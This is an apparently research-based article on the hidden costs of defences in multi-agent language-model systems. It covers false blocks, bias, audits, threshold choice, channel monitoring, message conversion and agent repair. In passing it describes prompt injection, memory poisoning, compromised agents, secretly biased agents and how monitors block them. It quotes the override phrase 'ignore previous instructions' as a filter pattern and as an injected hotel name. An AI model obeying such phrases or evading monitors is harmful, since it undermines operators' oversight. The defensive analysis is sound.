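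The false positive rate is the more direct measure of who is silenced, because it is the risk that an honest person's legitimate message will be blocked. Precision matters more to someone reviewing blocked messages and deciding how far to trust each block. If the reviewer assumed that all blocks were equally reliable, the Arabic speakers would be worse off, since nearly three quarters of their blocked messages were legitimate.

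If the bank estimated the base rates from its own filter's flags, a group whose dialect causes false alarms would appear to send more attacks. The bank might then use that apparent difference to justify a stricter threshold for the group.

### Groups that are more or less biased than their members

Agents that each treat applicants fairly may still reach an unfair decision together. Madigan and colleagues tested this in 20 groups of three language models. The models read short profiles from two public datasets and discussed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or was a high credit risk. The researchers compared each group's results for men and women with those of its models working alone.

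On the income task, three models had gaps in accuracy between men and women of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when they worked alone. As a group, they had a gap of 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on how the discussion was organised. Another three models had gaps of 9.5 to 10.9 points alone and 9.2 or 7.7 points as a group.

Across all comparisons on the income task, the median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% reduction, but in the worst 5% of cases the gap grew by 38% or more. On the credit task, the median change was an 8% reduction, but in the worst 5% of cases the gap grew by 45% or more. On both tasks, discussion typically reduced the gap in false positive rates but increased the gap in precision.

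Madigan and colleagues conclude that a bank can't predict a group's bias from its members' biases. The evidence supports testing the whole group, but the size of the extreme changes is less certain. The income tests covered only 488 people, so chance could explain part of a shift of two or three points. The largest relative increases, up to tenfold, can also arise when a model's gap started close to zero.

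Discussion can lead agents to prefer one option even when the choice doesn't involve groups of people. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that coordination can amplify, create or reverse agents' preferences between equivalent options, such as two names.

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict whether school students would pass or fail, and secretly told some of the agents to favour girls in borderline cases. They scored the resulting bias by adding the fall in girls' predicted failure rate to the rise in boys', both compared with a run without the instruction. A score of 0.10 could therefore mean that five more girls in every 100 were predicted to pass and five more boys in every 100 were predicted to fail.

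In the largest system, one agent explained patterns in the data, and another agent and a conventional statistical model each made a prediction. The system used the statistical model's prediction if the two agreed, and a judge agent decided if they didn't. With Gemini 3 in all three agent roles, biasing each agent separately produced scores of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Biasing all three at once produced a score of 0.366.

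The published scores don't support the general claim in the paper's abstract that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. In the same system, this was true only for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4's excess was small. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the separate scores add up to 0.184, but the joint score was 0.090. DeepSeek and Qwen also had joint scores below their sums.

### Can removing one agent tilt the outcome?

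Neither Madigan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested whether isolating an agent made the group more biased. But Wu and colleagues compared their largest system with a smaller one that lacked the statistical model and the judge. When only the prediction agent was biased towards girls, the smaller system's scores averaged about 0.21 across five language models, compared with about 0.05 for the larger system. A defence that wrongly removed the parts that check a biased agent could therefore make the decision much less fair. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the judge and how much from the statistical model.

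Removing a biased agent could have the opposite effect. With Gemini 3, the score fell from 0.366 to 0.141 when the other two agents had biased instructions but the judge did not. With DeepSeek, it rose slightly, from 0.083 to 0.106. But an agent given clean instructions still does its work, so this is not the same as removing it.

A small voting example shows why the result depends on which agent goes and on what happens next. Suppose the bank's income, credit and fraud agents vote on creditworthy applicants, and two votes are enough for approval. All three approve 90% of the applicants with local records. For applicants with foreign records, the credit agent, which can read those records, also approves 90%, but the other two approve only 60%. If the votes are independent, these are the approval rates:

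| Agents that vote | Local records | Foreign records | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 97.2% | 79.2% | 18 |
| Credit agent isolated, both others must approve | 81% | 36% | 45 |
| Fraud agent isolated, both others must approve | 81% | 54% | 27 |
| Credit agent isolated, one approval is enough | 99% | 84% | 15 |

Isolating the credit agent raises the gap from 18 points to 45 if the bank still requires two approvals. If it requires only one, the gap narrows slightly, but the bank would probably approve more people who can't repay.

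The credit agent might also be the most likely to be isolated by mistake, because its messages quote foreign documents and so differ from the other agents' messages. If so, a filter's difficulty with a language would affect applicants both through the messages it blocked and through the loss of the only agent that could read their records.

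## How can false blocks be detected?

When a filter lets a message through, the bank can later see the result. For example, if the decision agent acts on the message and approves a loan, the bank learns whether the applicant repays. When the filter blocks a message, the bank can't see what would have happened if the message had gone through, so it can't compare that with what did happen.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime, but it can observe this only for defendants a judge released. Medicine has a related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983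 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients, their estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the affected fields.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a process in which a model scores each case and the decision-maker learns the outcome only if the score passes a threshold, so nobody can calculate the model's error on the rejected cases. If the bank retrained its filter only on messages with known results, the credit agent's blocked correction would never enter the training data, and the filter could keep making the same mistake.

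Unlike the court, the bank can review its blocks if it keeps the text of blocked messages, because someone can still read a message and judge whether it was legitimate. The only thing missing is how the message would have affected the decision. After an agent is isolated, even the text may be missing, because without channels the agent may never write the replies it would otherwise have sent.

### Attack-free runs

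The easiest way to detect false blocks is to run the system without any attacks, so that testers can count every block as false without reading the messages. Yet *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but omit its false positive rate. The survey notes that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

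Studies that do include attack-free runs often report only whether the agents finished their tasks, which can hide many false blocks. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing attacks and defences in multi-agent systems. In these tasks, GPT-5.4 agents fixed separate issues in the same software repository while a smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, monitored them. The monitor scored each message and tool call in isolation for suspicion, from 0 to 1, and blocked any that scored 0.5 or more.

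With no attacker present, the monitor made 27 blocks across 14 of the 50 tasks (28%). The agents still finished all 50 tasks because they tried again in other ways, but finishing a task did not mean fixing every issue. They resolved 52.0% of the issues with the monitor and 55.5% without it. Both conditions used the same tasks, so Hagag and colleagues could compare them task by task. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 9.0 percentage points to a gain of 2.0, so the monitor may have substantially reduced the share of issues resolved or not reduced it at all.

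An agent can retry only if it knows about the block. ORBIT's monitor notifies an agent when it blocks a tool call, but it removes blocked messages from the conversation without notice. The total of 27 covers both tool calls and messages, so the result doesn't show that agents recover from lost messages. At the bank, the credit agent would have no reason to repeat its correction if it believed the decision agent had read it.

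ORBIT's Dual-LLM defence had the opposite pattern. A second model without tools reads whatever the tools return and passes on a summary, so the defence rewrites content rather than blocking it. On a set of web-browsing tasks, completion was 90.5% (38 of 42) without the defence and 80.8% (42 of 52) with it. The comparison is weak because different language models judged the two conditions and ten of the undefended tasks never reached the judge. If all ten had failed, the undefended rate would have been 73%, lower than the defended one. Even ignoring the missing tasks, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 24 percentage points with the defence to a gain of 4.

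The coding tasks provide better evidence, again because the comparison is task by task. Agents resolved 9.2 percentage points fewer issues with Dual-LLM (interval 4.5 to 14.0). An auditor who counted only blocks would have given Dual-LLM a perfect score, and one who checked only task completion would have found nothing wrong with the monitor.

### How many runs are enough?

A small test can also fail to reveal the harm a defence does. Miao and colleagues report runs of BlindGuard without attacks, in which undefended groups answered 90.0% of one set of commonsense questions correctly in all four communication graphs. Groups with BlindGuard scored 90.0% in three graphs and 88.3% in the random one, while groups with G-Safeguard scored from 88.3% to 91.7%. On a second set, groups answered every question correctly both without a defence and with BlindGuard. Miao and colleagues conclude that BlindGuard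 can run safely without significantly disrupting normal work.

These percentages differ in steps of about 1.67 points, which suggests 60 questions per cell, with 53, 54 or 55 correct answers. The attack success rates for the same questions support this, because they are multiples of a third of a point, as expected if five honest agents each answered 60 questions, giving 300 answers. *SAIGuard* (2026), which follows the same set-up, has eight agents, of which three are under attack and five are honest.

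If there were 60 questions, the 95% interval around 90% runs from about 80% to 95%. To plan a test that would detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, a tester can use the formula

runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% therefore takes about 680 runs per condition. With 60 runs per condition, the test would detect that fall only about 13% of the time, and accuracy would have to drop to roughly 70% for the test to have 80% power.

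Asking the same questions in both conditions reduces the number of questions needed, because only those whose result changes carry information about the difference. Suppose a defence turns 7% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, again a net fall of five points. About 280 questions, each run both ways, would be enough. The tester should report both kinds of change, because BlindGuard's net loss of one answer in the random graph, for example, could come from one lost answer, or from four lost and three gained.

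Testing on more questions still wouldn't show how many honest agents BlindGuard isolated. Accuracy fell by at most one question in each cell, but if BlindGuard flagged three agents per group, as it did in most of its other tests, it isolated 180 of the 480 honest agents in each cell. Counting the isolated honest agents would have required no extra runs.

### Three costs at once

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured loss of accuracy and two other drawbacks, though for a single agent with long-term memory. The agent read 150 turns from each of five long conversations, stored memories as it went, and then answered 255 questions. No conversation contained an attack, and Bhowmik ran every condition three times.

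The four defences were meant to stop memory poisoning. Sanitisation blocks any turn that matches one of eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions". Provenance checking blocks turns that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a language model to check whether each turn is suspicious before the agent stores anything from it. The reranker acts later and uses the same model to check whether each memory that the agent retrieves for a question can be trusted. In the table, the false-quarantine rate is the share of legitimate turns or memories that a defence withheld.

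| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Extra tokens | False-quarantine rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | includes zero | 0% | 0% |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | includes zero | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

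The reranker didn't detectably reduce accuracy, but it withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. It judged a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, so it dropped each distrusted memory 2.4 times on average. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of these drops without seeing the agent's answers and found that the content justified only 2. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question. The agent usually didn't need the missing memory, but in 3 of those 26 cases it answered correctly without the defence and incorrectly with it.

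Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gain with anomaly detection as a benefit of the defence. The detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, which changed the memories that the agent formed afterwards. Rebuilding the memory store can by itself change results a great deal. In one conversation, accuracy was 6 points higher with sanitisation and 9 points higher with provenance checking, although neither defence ever blocked anything. A tester who ran only that conversation could have wrongly credited either defence with a large improvement.

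An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but that version used a different language model to answer the questions in the reranker condition. Bhowmik later ran that model without any defence and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. The corrected study is still small and could easily have missed a drop in accuracy of one or two points.

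### Logging without blocking

Attack-free tests only cover tasks that the tester chose. To see how a filter treats real traffic, an operator can have it score live messages and log the ones it would have blocked, while still delivering them all. Engineers call this shadow mode. It requires little beyond computing time and storage, but the filter gives no protection in the meantime. The log may also contain applicants' private papers, so the bank would have to limit who can read it.

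Logging scores is better than logging only verdicts, because the operator can then see what other thresholds would have flagged. ORBIT's monitor records every score for this reason. In the coding tasks, its false blocks fell from 27 at a threshold of 0.5 to 10 at 0.8 and 3 at 0.9. Attacks by a compromised agent succeeded 12%, 20% and 30% of the time at those thresholds, respectively, compared with 72% without a defence.

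A shadow-mode log can't show how agents would have reacted to a real block. In ORBIT, agents tried again after a block, and the monitor may have blocked some of those attempts too, which would help explain how 14 tasks produced 27 blocks. In shadow mode there would have been nothing to retry, so the log might have contained fewer flags. The difference is greater for isolation. An agent that the defence would have isolated in the first round keeps talking in the second and influences what the others write, so every later score comes from a conversation that wouldn't have happened with the defence switched on.

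Live traffic may also contain attacks, so a flag in the log isn't necessarily an error. Someone has to read the messages.

### Reading a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of blocked messages gives an unbiased estimate of how many blocks were mistakes. If reviewers looked only at blocks that someone complained about, the selective labels problem would return, since the credit agent can't complain about a block it doesn't know about.

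Reviewers also need a random sample of delivered messages, because without one they can't tell how common each kind of message is in legitimate traffic. Suppose they find that 40% of the wrongly blocked messages were objections to another agent's view. That would be alarming if objections made up 5% of the bank's legitimate traffic, but not if they made up 40%.

Reviewing a sample of delivered messages can also reveal attacks that the filter missed, but it is inefficient. If one delivered message in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. Reviewers who mistake 2% of legitimate messages for attacks will wrongly flag about six of those 300, so their errors can easily outnumber the real attacks. A second reviewer should therefore check every message that the first one calls malicious.

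The reviewers need the case file, but they shouldn't know which messages the filter blocked, because that could influence their judgement. Without the city's record of the renumbered street, a person reading the credit agent's message could judge it no better than the filter could. Some cases will remain unclear even with the file. Bhowmik's annotator was unsure about 4 of the 50 dropped memories. Bhowmik decided those four and found that the content justified dropping two of them, the only justified drops among the 50.

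### Planted dissent and matched pairs

Correct objections may be too rare for a random sample to contain many, so testers can write their own. They take closed cases with known answers, have one agent state a well-founded objection, and count how often it arrives. For each objection, they should also send a message that reports the same facts but agrees with the group. If the filter blocks 14% of the objections and 2% of the agreements, the difference must come from the disagreement or the words that express it, because the facts are the same.

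The test also works for isolation, but the tester has to allow for chance. A defence that always isolates three of eight agents would isolate a planted dissenter 37.5% of the time if it chose at random, so only a higher rate shows that dissent raises the risk of isolation.

Planted messages can't show how often filters block objections that agents raise in real use. They also reflect the writing habits of whoever wrote them. Several test sets for filters share this weakness because a language model wrote their harmless sentences. The tests should run in a copy of the system, because an invented objection could change the decision on a real application.

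A tester can apply the same idea to people's language with matched pairs, which are two versions of a message that differ only in dialect, or only in a name or stated identity. The tester counts the pairs in which the filter blocked one version and delivered the other, since only those pairs show a difference in treatment. If the filter blocked only the dialect version in 22 of 400 pairs and only the standard version in 6, the block rate for dialect would be 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.6 points.

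Wang and Song's results on reclaimed slurs showed that a matched test can greatly underestimate how many messages a group loses. The converted text also has to be something a speaker of the dialect would write, so the bank should ask speakers to write or check it.

### Replaying the decision

None of these methods shows whether a particular false block changed a decision. To find out, the bank can return to the moment before the block, run the rest of the case several times with the message delivered and several times with it withheld, and compare the decisions. This takes more resources than the other methods.

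Researchers also use the reverse procedure, deleting something that an agent did receive. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results, keeps the recorded steps before that point, and reruns the steps after it. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document alone, which is too strong a claim if the agent could have acted differently even with the document. Bhowmik set the model's temperature to 0, which should make its output repeatable, but the undefended agent's accuracy on the same conversation still varied by up to 3 points between runs. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces single turns in a conversation and runs selected cases twice more to check that the effect recurs.

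*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) sets a clear standard for comparing an agent's responses with its full context and with chosen messages deleted. The researchers sampled the deciding agent's response repeatedly under both conditions. They counted a predicted reduction as confirmed if the response in question became at most half as frequent and the two 95% intervals didn't overlap. They also tested for redundancy, where deleting any single message has a limited effect but deleting a whole group of similar ones has a large effect. A false block can therefore look harmless in a replay if another agent made the same point.

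A restored message can also change what happens after it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* reuses the user's recorded messages, though the user might have replied differently to a changed conversation. Similarly, if the bank reran only the decision agent, it would miss any effect that the credit agent's message had on the fraud agent. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a review, describes a method for cooperating agents, called C3, that is closer to what the bank needs. C3 fixes the history before one agent's decision, samples alternative messages or actions for that agent, and compares the downstream results.

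Replaying 100 blocked messages 20 times each way would take 4,000 runs. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a first step that needs less computation. A small model trained on past replays ranks the events in a new record by their likely effect, without calling a language model. The ranking can help the bank find its most harmful blocks, but it can't be used to estimate the average harm per block because the top-ranked events aren't a random sample.

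### A worked audit

Suppose the bank is deciding whether to switch on a new filter. The figures below are invented, but an auditor would make the same calculations. Before collecting data, the bank sets four limits. The false positive rate must be below 3% overall and below 5% for dissenting messages, the gap in that rate between standard English and a dialect common among its applicants must be below 2 percentage points, and the accuracy of the decisions must not fall by more than 4 points.

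For a month, the new filter scores 20,000 messages in shadow mode while the old filter does the blocking. The new filter flags 600. The auditor draws 200 of these at random, adds 400 of the 19,400 unflagged messages, shuffles them and gives them to two reviewers along with the case files. At two minutes per message, the two reviewers need 40 hours in total.

The reviewers find that 150 of the 200 flagged messages were legitimate, and they find no attacks among the 400 unflagged messages. Each flagged message in the sample represents three, so the filter would have blocked about 450 legitimate messages in the month. The estimated false positive rate is 450 ÷ (450 + 19,400), or 2.3%, which is within the limit.

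The sample is much less informative about missed attacks. When 400 messages contain none, the true share could still be as high as 0.75% (a common approximation is 3 divided by the sample size), or about 145 missed attacks in the month. The filter caught about 150, so it may have caught nearly all the attacks or only about half. The bank would need a separate test with planted attacks to find out.

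The reviewers also marked every message that contradicted the view of most agents. There were 60 among the 150 wrongly flagged messages and 20 among the 400 unflagged ones. Scaled up to the whole month, this gives:

| | Dissent | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and flagged | 180 | 270 |
| Legitimate and not flagged | 970 | 18,430 |
| False positive rate | 15.7% | 1.4% |

The estimate for dissent is rough because it depends on only 20 unflagged messages, but the rate still lies between about 11% and 22%, far above the 5% limit. The auditor then plants 300 correct objections and 300 agreements containing the same facts in copies of closed cases. The filter blocks 42 of the objections (14%) and 6 of the agreements (2%), so the subjects agents tend to disagree about don't fully explain the high rate.

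For dialect, the auditor uses 400 matched pairs and finds the 4-point gap given earlier, with an interval of 1.4 to 6.6 points. The best estimate is twice the 2-point limit, but the interval includes gaps the bank would accept. If 700 pairs showed the same gap, the interval would start just above the limit.

The accuracy test uses 400 closed applications with known right answers and no attacker. The agents decide 360 correctly without the filter and 354 with it. With the filter, 14 decisions change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 0.8, so the filter passes.

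Finally, the auditor replays each case behind the 60 wrongly flagged objections, 20 times with the objection delivered and 20 times without it, letting all the agents respond afresh. In the baker's case, the decision agent recommends approval in 15 of 20 runs with the explanation about the street and in 4 of 20 without it. The rate falls by more than half, and the intervals (53% to 89%, and 8% to 42%) don't overlap. Nine of the 60 objections meet this standard. If each of the month's 180 wrongly flagged objections concerned a different application, the filter would have changed the likely decision on about 27 applications, with a plausible range of 15 to 47.

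The bank should leave the filter in shadow mode because the filter clearly failed on dissent and the dialect test needs more pairs. The filter did meet the limits on overall errors and accuracy, the two figures an operator would be most likely to check.

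## Which interventions lose less legitimate content?

Besides turning its filter on or off, the bank in the audit can change how much evidence the filter needs, which channels it covers, and whether the system blocks, converts or corrects a message that looks suspicious.

### How likely must harm be?

Let L be the cost of losing a legitimate message, H the cost of delivering a harmful one, and p the probability that a particular message is harmful. Delivering the message has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. Blocking is cheaper when p × H > (1 − p) × L, which simplifies to

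p > L ÷ (L + H)

If delivering a harmful message does nine times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one (H = 9, L = 1), the filter should block any message with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. About nine in ten messages just above that threshold are legitimate, but blocking them all still does less damage than delivering them all.

One threshold rarely suits every channel because L and H vary between channels. When the credit agent writes to the income agent, a lost message may matter little, since the credit agent can also report to the decision agent directly. An L of 1 and an H of 9 might be reasonable there, giving a threshold of 10%. On the channel between the credit agent and the decision agent, a lost message may matter more, because the decision agent may have no other source for the explanation about the street. If that raises L to 6, the threshold rises to 40%. If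 the decision agent could also pay out loans without human approval, H might rise to 54, which would bring the threshold back to 10%.

The right cut-off for a filter's score also depends on how common attacks are on the channel. If the score assumes that harmful and safe messages are equally common, as Lek and colleagues' does, and the real share of harmful messages is b, the filter should block a message with score s when

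s ÷ (1 − s) > (L ÷ H) × (1 − b) ÷ b

With L = 1 and H = 9, the cut-off is 0.50 on a channel where 10% of messages are harmful, 0.92 where 1% are, and 0.99 where 0.1% are. The common default of 0.5 would therefore block far too much on a channel that attackers rarely reach.

Isolation needs its own calculation because it removes an agent's future messages as well as the suspicious one. If cutting off an honest agent would lose ten useful messages, and a malicious agent would send only one harmful message, L becomes 10 while H stays at 9. The system should then isolate an agent only if it is more than 53% likely to be malicious. If a malicious agent would instead send ten harmful messages, H becomes 90 and the threshold returns to 10%.

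An operator can also send doubtful messages to a person for review. If each review counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale as L = 1 and H = 9, and the reviewer is always right, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to deliver messages with less than a 2.2% chance of being harmful, block those above 80%, and review the rest. The filter then decides fewer cases on weak evidence, though a busy system may produce more doubtful messages than its reviewers can read.

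All these thresholds depend on estimates of L and H, and the bank has a reason to underestimate L. If it counts only its own losses, it leaves out most of what the baker loses from a wrongful refusal.

### Filtering only some channels

A filter that covers fewer channels puts fewer legitimate messages at risk. *MESA* (Li, Domico et al., 2026) ranks a system's channels by how much damage a corrupted message on each could do, and finds that much of the damage comes from a few channels. In a customer-service system whose agents held different records, the most dangerous fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

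MESA ranks channels without using any record of past attacks. It ranks them on each of eight measures and averages the ranks. Six measures are calculated from the communication graph, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents use a channel. The other two come from attack-free runs, in which the researchers removed a channel or replaced its messages with empty filler and measured how far accuracy fell.

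Li and colleagues then placed a detector on some of the customer-service channels. The detector compares each message with the evidence its recipient has from other sources. If the two conflict, the system replaces the message with a neutral placeholder, and later agents continue from there.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Utility in attack-free runs | False positive rate per message |
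|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% | 14.1% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% | 14.8% |
| 40%, chosen by MESA | 33.1% | 92.0% | 14.2% |
| 40%, chosen at random | 21.6% | 94.7% | 14.8% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% | 14.0% |

Monitoring every channel prevented only 1.8 percentage points more attacks than monitoring MESA's top fifth of channels, and it lowered utility by a further 2.4 points. This evidence is weak, because the 95% intervals for prevention overlap widely, from 21% to 44% for the top fifth and from 16% to 54% for all channels. The test had 20 tasks and ten combinations of model and graph, so 2.4 points is about five runs.

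With a fifth of the channels monitored, MESA prevented more than twice as many attacks as random placement but lost 4.1 more points of utility. Both policies made about 3,000 checks with nearly the same false positive rate, so they probably blocked similar numbers of legitimate messages. Utility appears to mean the share of tasks that the agents still get right with the detector, out of those they get right without it. If so, MESA's placement made the agents fail 6.7% of those tasks, and random placement 2.6%.

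MESA's ranking probably explains the difference. It favours channels the system can't do without, where a false block does the most damage. MESA's placement lost about 0.21 points of utility for each percentage point of attacks prevented, and random placement lost about 0.19. MESA makes better use of a limited number of checks, but in this test it lost no less legitimate work for each attack it stopped.

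The threshold rule can help an operator choose between these policies. Let L now be the harm from spoiling an honest task and H the harm from a successful attack, again with H nine times L. Monitoring the top fifth of channels ranked by MESA is better than monitoring nothing if attackers target more than about 2.3% of tasks. Monitoring every channel is the best of the three only if they target more than about 13%. Both figures are rough because the underlying measurements are uncertain.

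Choosing channels also doesn't make the detector more accurate. Its false positive rate stayed near 14% under every policy, far above the 3% limit in the bank's audit. The detector is designed to flag messages that contradict the recipient's other evidence, so it could easily block the credit agent's explanation of the two addresses.

Li and colleagues used the same detector threshold on every channel. Raising it on the most important channels would avoid some of the most serious false blocks, but harmful messages also do the most damage there. If the loss from a false block (L) and the harm from a missed harmful message (H) rise by the same factor, their ratio stays the same and so does the best threshold.

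MESA helps less when the agents share information. In a software-engineering system where every agent had the full specification, its top channels covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than randomly chosen channels did. A fixed choice of channels is also easy to exploit if attackers learn it. In sparse networks with two protected channels, attackers succeeded 9% of the time when they knew only the ranking, and 58% of the time when they also knew which channels were protected. Choosing the two channels at random from the top four before each run lowered the better-informed attackers' success rate to 48%, but raised the others' to 13%. It would also keep false blocks from always falling on the same agents.

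### Converting messages into fixed fields

A system can also deliver only the parts of a message that fit a form. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind for a personal assistant that deals with other companies' agents. The design has two parts, which the paper calls firewalls.

The first firewall uses a language model to turn the other agent's incoming messages into fields, such as travel dates and price per night. Ordinary software then deletes any field that isn't on an approved list and any value of the wrong type. It also replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". Flattery, false urgency and hidden commands have no field, so they don't reach the assistant.

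The second firewall makes the user's personal data less precise before the assistant reads it, so the assistant can't reveal the exact details. For example, it changes a street address in Paris to "Paris area" and an exact age to "adult".

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the firewalls on 864 attacks in travel planning, insurance and property. When GPT-5 ran the agents, the firewalls reduced the success rate of attacks on the user's privacy from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of attacks meant to manipulate the assistant from 60.4% to 3.4%.

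Task quality reportedly stayed the same or improved, but not on every measure. Under privacy attacks, the average rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 7.99 to 8.35, but the share of required items they covered fell from 96.6% to 91.5%, so they left out more than twice as many. GPT-5's travel plans hardly changed, so most of the fall must have come from insurance and property. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, coverage rose from 82.8% to 92.9%.

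All of these runs contained an attack, so some of the improvement may have come from preventing the attacker from distracting or manipulating the assistant. The results also don't show what harm the firewalls do when nobody is attacking.

Tests of each firewall on its own suggest that converting messages loses more legitimate content than making personal data less precise. In travel planning under privacy attacks, GPT-5's plans covered 96.6% of the required items with no firewall, 98.8% when only the personal data was made less precise, and 95.6% when only the messages were converted. The drop with message conversion is small enough that it could be due to chance.

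### When an objection has no field

The worked example in the same paper shows how a converter can lose harmless content. A travel agent recommends a Berlin hotel with "a great spa", mentions that many companies have corporate rates that could save 15–20%, and asks for the user's employer. The converter gives the assistant the hotel's price, star rating and location, but leaves out the spa, the discount and the question. Leaving out the question protects the user's privacy, but the user may miss a real discount.

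In a more serious example, a travel company's agent asked for a user's prescriptions to check whether climbing and diving would be safe. The benchmark treats this as a privacy attack. The form had no field for the question, so the assistant never saw it and replied that the user had no special medical requirements that would affect the activities, although the user was taking an antidepressant and two other medicines. The benchmark counts the exchange as a success because the assistant revealed nothing, but a diving company with an honest reason to ask would have received the same unfounded reassurance.

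At the bank, a form might have one field for whether the addresses match and another for the recommendation. The credit agent's message would become "addresses match: no; recommendation: approve". The decision agent would learn that the credit agent disagreed with the others, but not that the city had renumbered the street, so it could reasonably dismiss the recommendation as a mistake. As with a summary, the log would contain no record of a block.

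Rare objections are especially likely to lack a field. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model derive the fields for each domain from eight conversations without attacks, four for each of two users. If one conversation in 200 contained a certain kind of objection, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of the eight included it (1 − 0.995⁸). The researchers suggest adding more example conversations if the form proves too restrictive, but the operator first has to notice what is missing. A list of deleted fields won't help if the language model never created a field for the objection.

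The bank could keep the original messages and compare a sample of them with their converted versions. It could also add a field for objections, where an agent picks a reason from a fixed list and cites a document that the decision agent can fetch from a trusted source. The credit agent could then choose "address changed by the city" and cite the city's record. A free-text field would carry any objection, but it would also let attackers write whatever they liked.

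The problem is harder in an open network, where one side writes the form. If the bank's form had no field for a rival's offer, the baker's agent couldn't use that offer to bargain, even if it described the terms honestly. Less precise data can hurt her too. If the bank required a monthly income of €2,900 and her agent could only give a range of €2,000 to €3,000, the bank might refuse her even though she earned €2,950.

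### Repairing agents

Cutting off an attacker doesn't undo its influence on the agents that already believe it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call these agents "infected" in *INFA-GUARD* and found that they keep spreading the attacker's claims. After three rounds in their tests, the attack success rate was 30% higher for tool attacks and 11% higher for poisoned memories when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

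The INFA-Guard defence treats attackers and infected agents differently. It replaces an agent it classifies as an attacker with a copy of one it classifies as honest. An infected agent stays in the conversation, but a language model removes the misleading content from its reply. An honest agent that has made one mistake can therefore keep contributing, which it couldn't do if it were permanently isolated.

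In randomly connected groups running on GPT-4o-mini, 67.5% of agents without a defence gave harmful or incorrect responses after three rounds of tool attacks, compared with 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. For attacks that poisoned agents' memories, the shares were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%, respectively.

Replacing an agent keeps the communication graph intact but loses what that agent contributed. The replacement is a copy of an honest agent, with the same model, role, memory and tools. If INFA-Guard mistook the bank's credit agent for an attacker, it might replace it with a second intake agent. All twelve channels would still work, but no agent would check the applicant's credit or know about the street. The loss would be smaller in a group whose agents all have the same role and information.

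INFA-Guard could also mistake an honest change of mind for an infection. Its detector uses the difference between an agent's latest response and its previous one, because agents often change their answers after an attacker persuades them. But an honest agent also changes its answer when it accepts a correction. If an agent's infection score keeps rising, INFA-Guard can reclassify its neighbours as attackers or infected agents, which could include the agent that made the correction. Training on labelled attacks may teach the detector to tell these cases apart, but the attack success rate doesn't show how often it confuses them.

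### Correcting one sentence at a time

A more precise repair changes only the sentences that seem false. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called STAR that splits each message into sentences. A language model labels each sentence true or false, gives a confidence level, and writes a correction for any it labels false.

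STAR then adds up the model's confidence for the sentences it labeled false. If the total exceeds a threshold, STAR inserts the corrections into the message and excludes the agent's answer from the final vote. It doesn't change the sentences labeled true, so even an attacker's message can contribute correct facts.

Luo and colleagues tested STAR in groups of five agents, two of them malicious. Averaged across three language models, three sets of questions and two kinds of attack, the groups answered 33% of questions correctly without a defence and 70% with STAR. Some of this gain may come from having another model work on the questions, since its corrections can point to the right answer. STAR also roughly doubled the number of tokens used.

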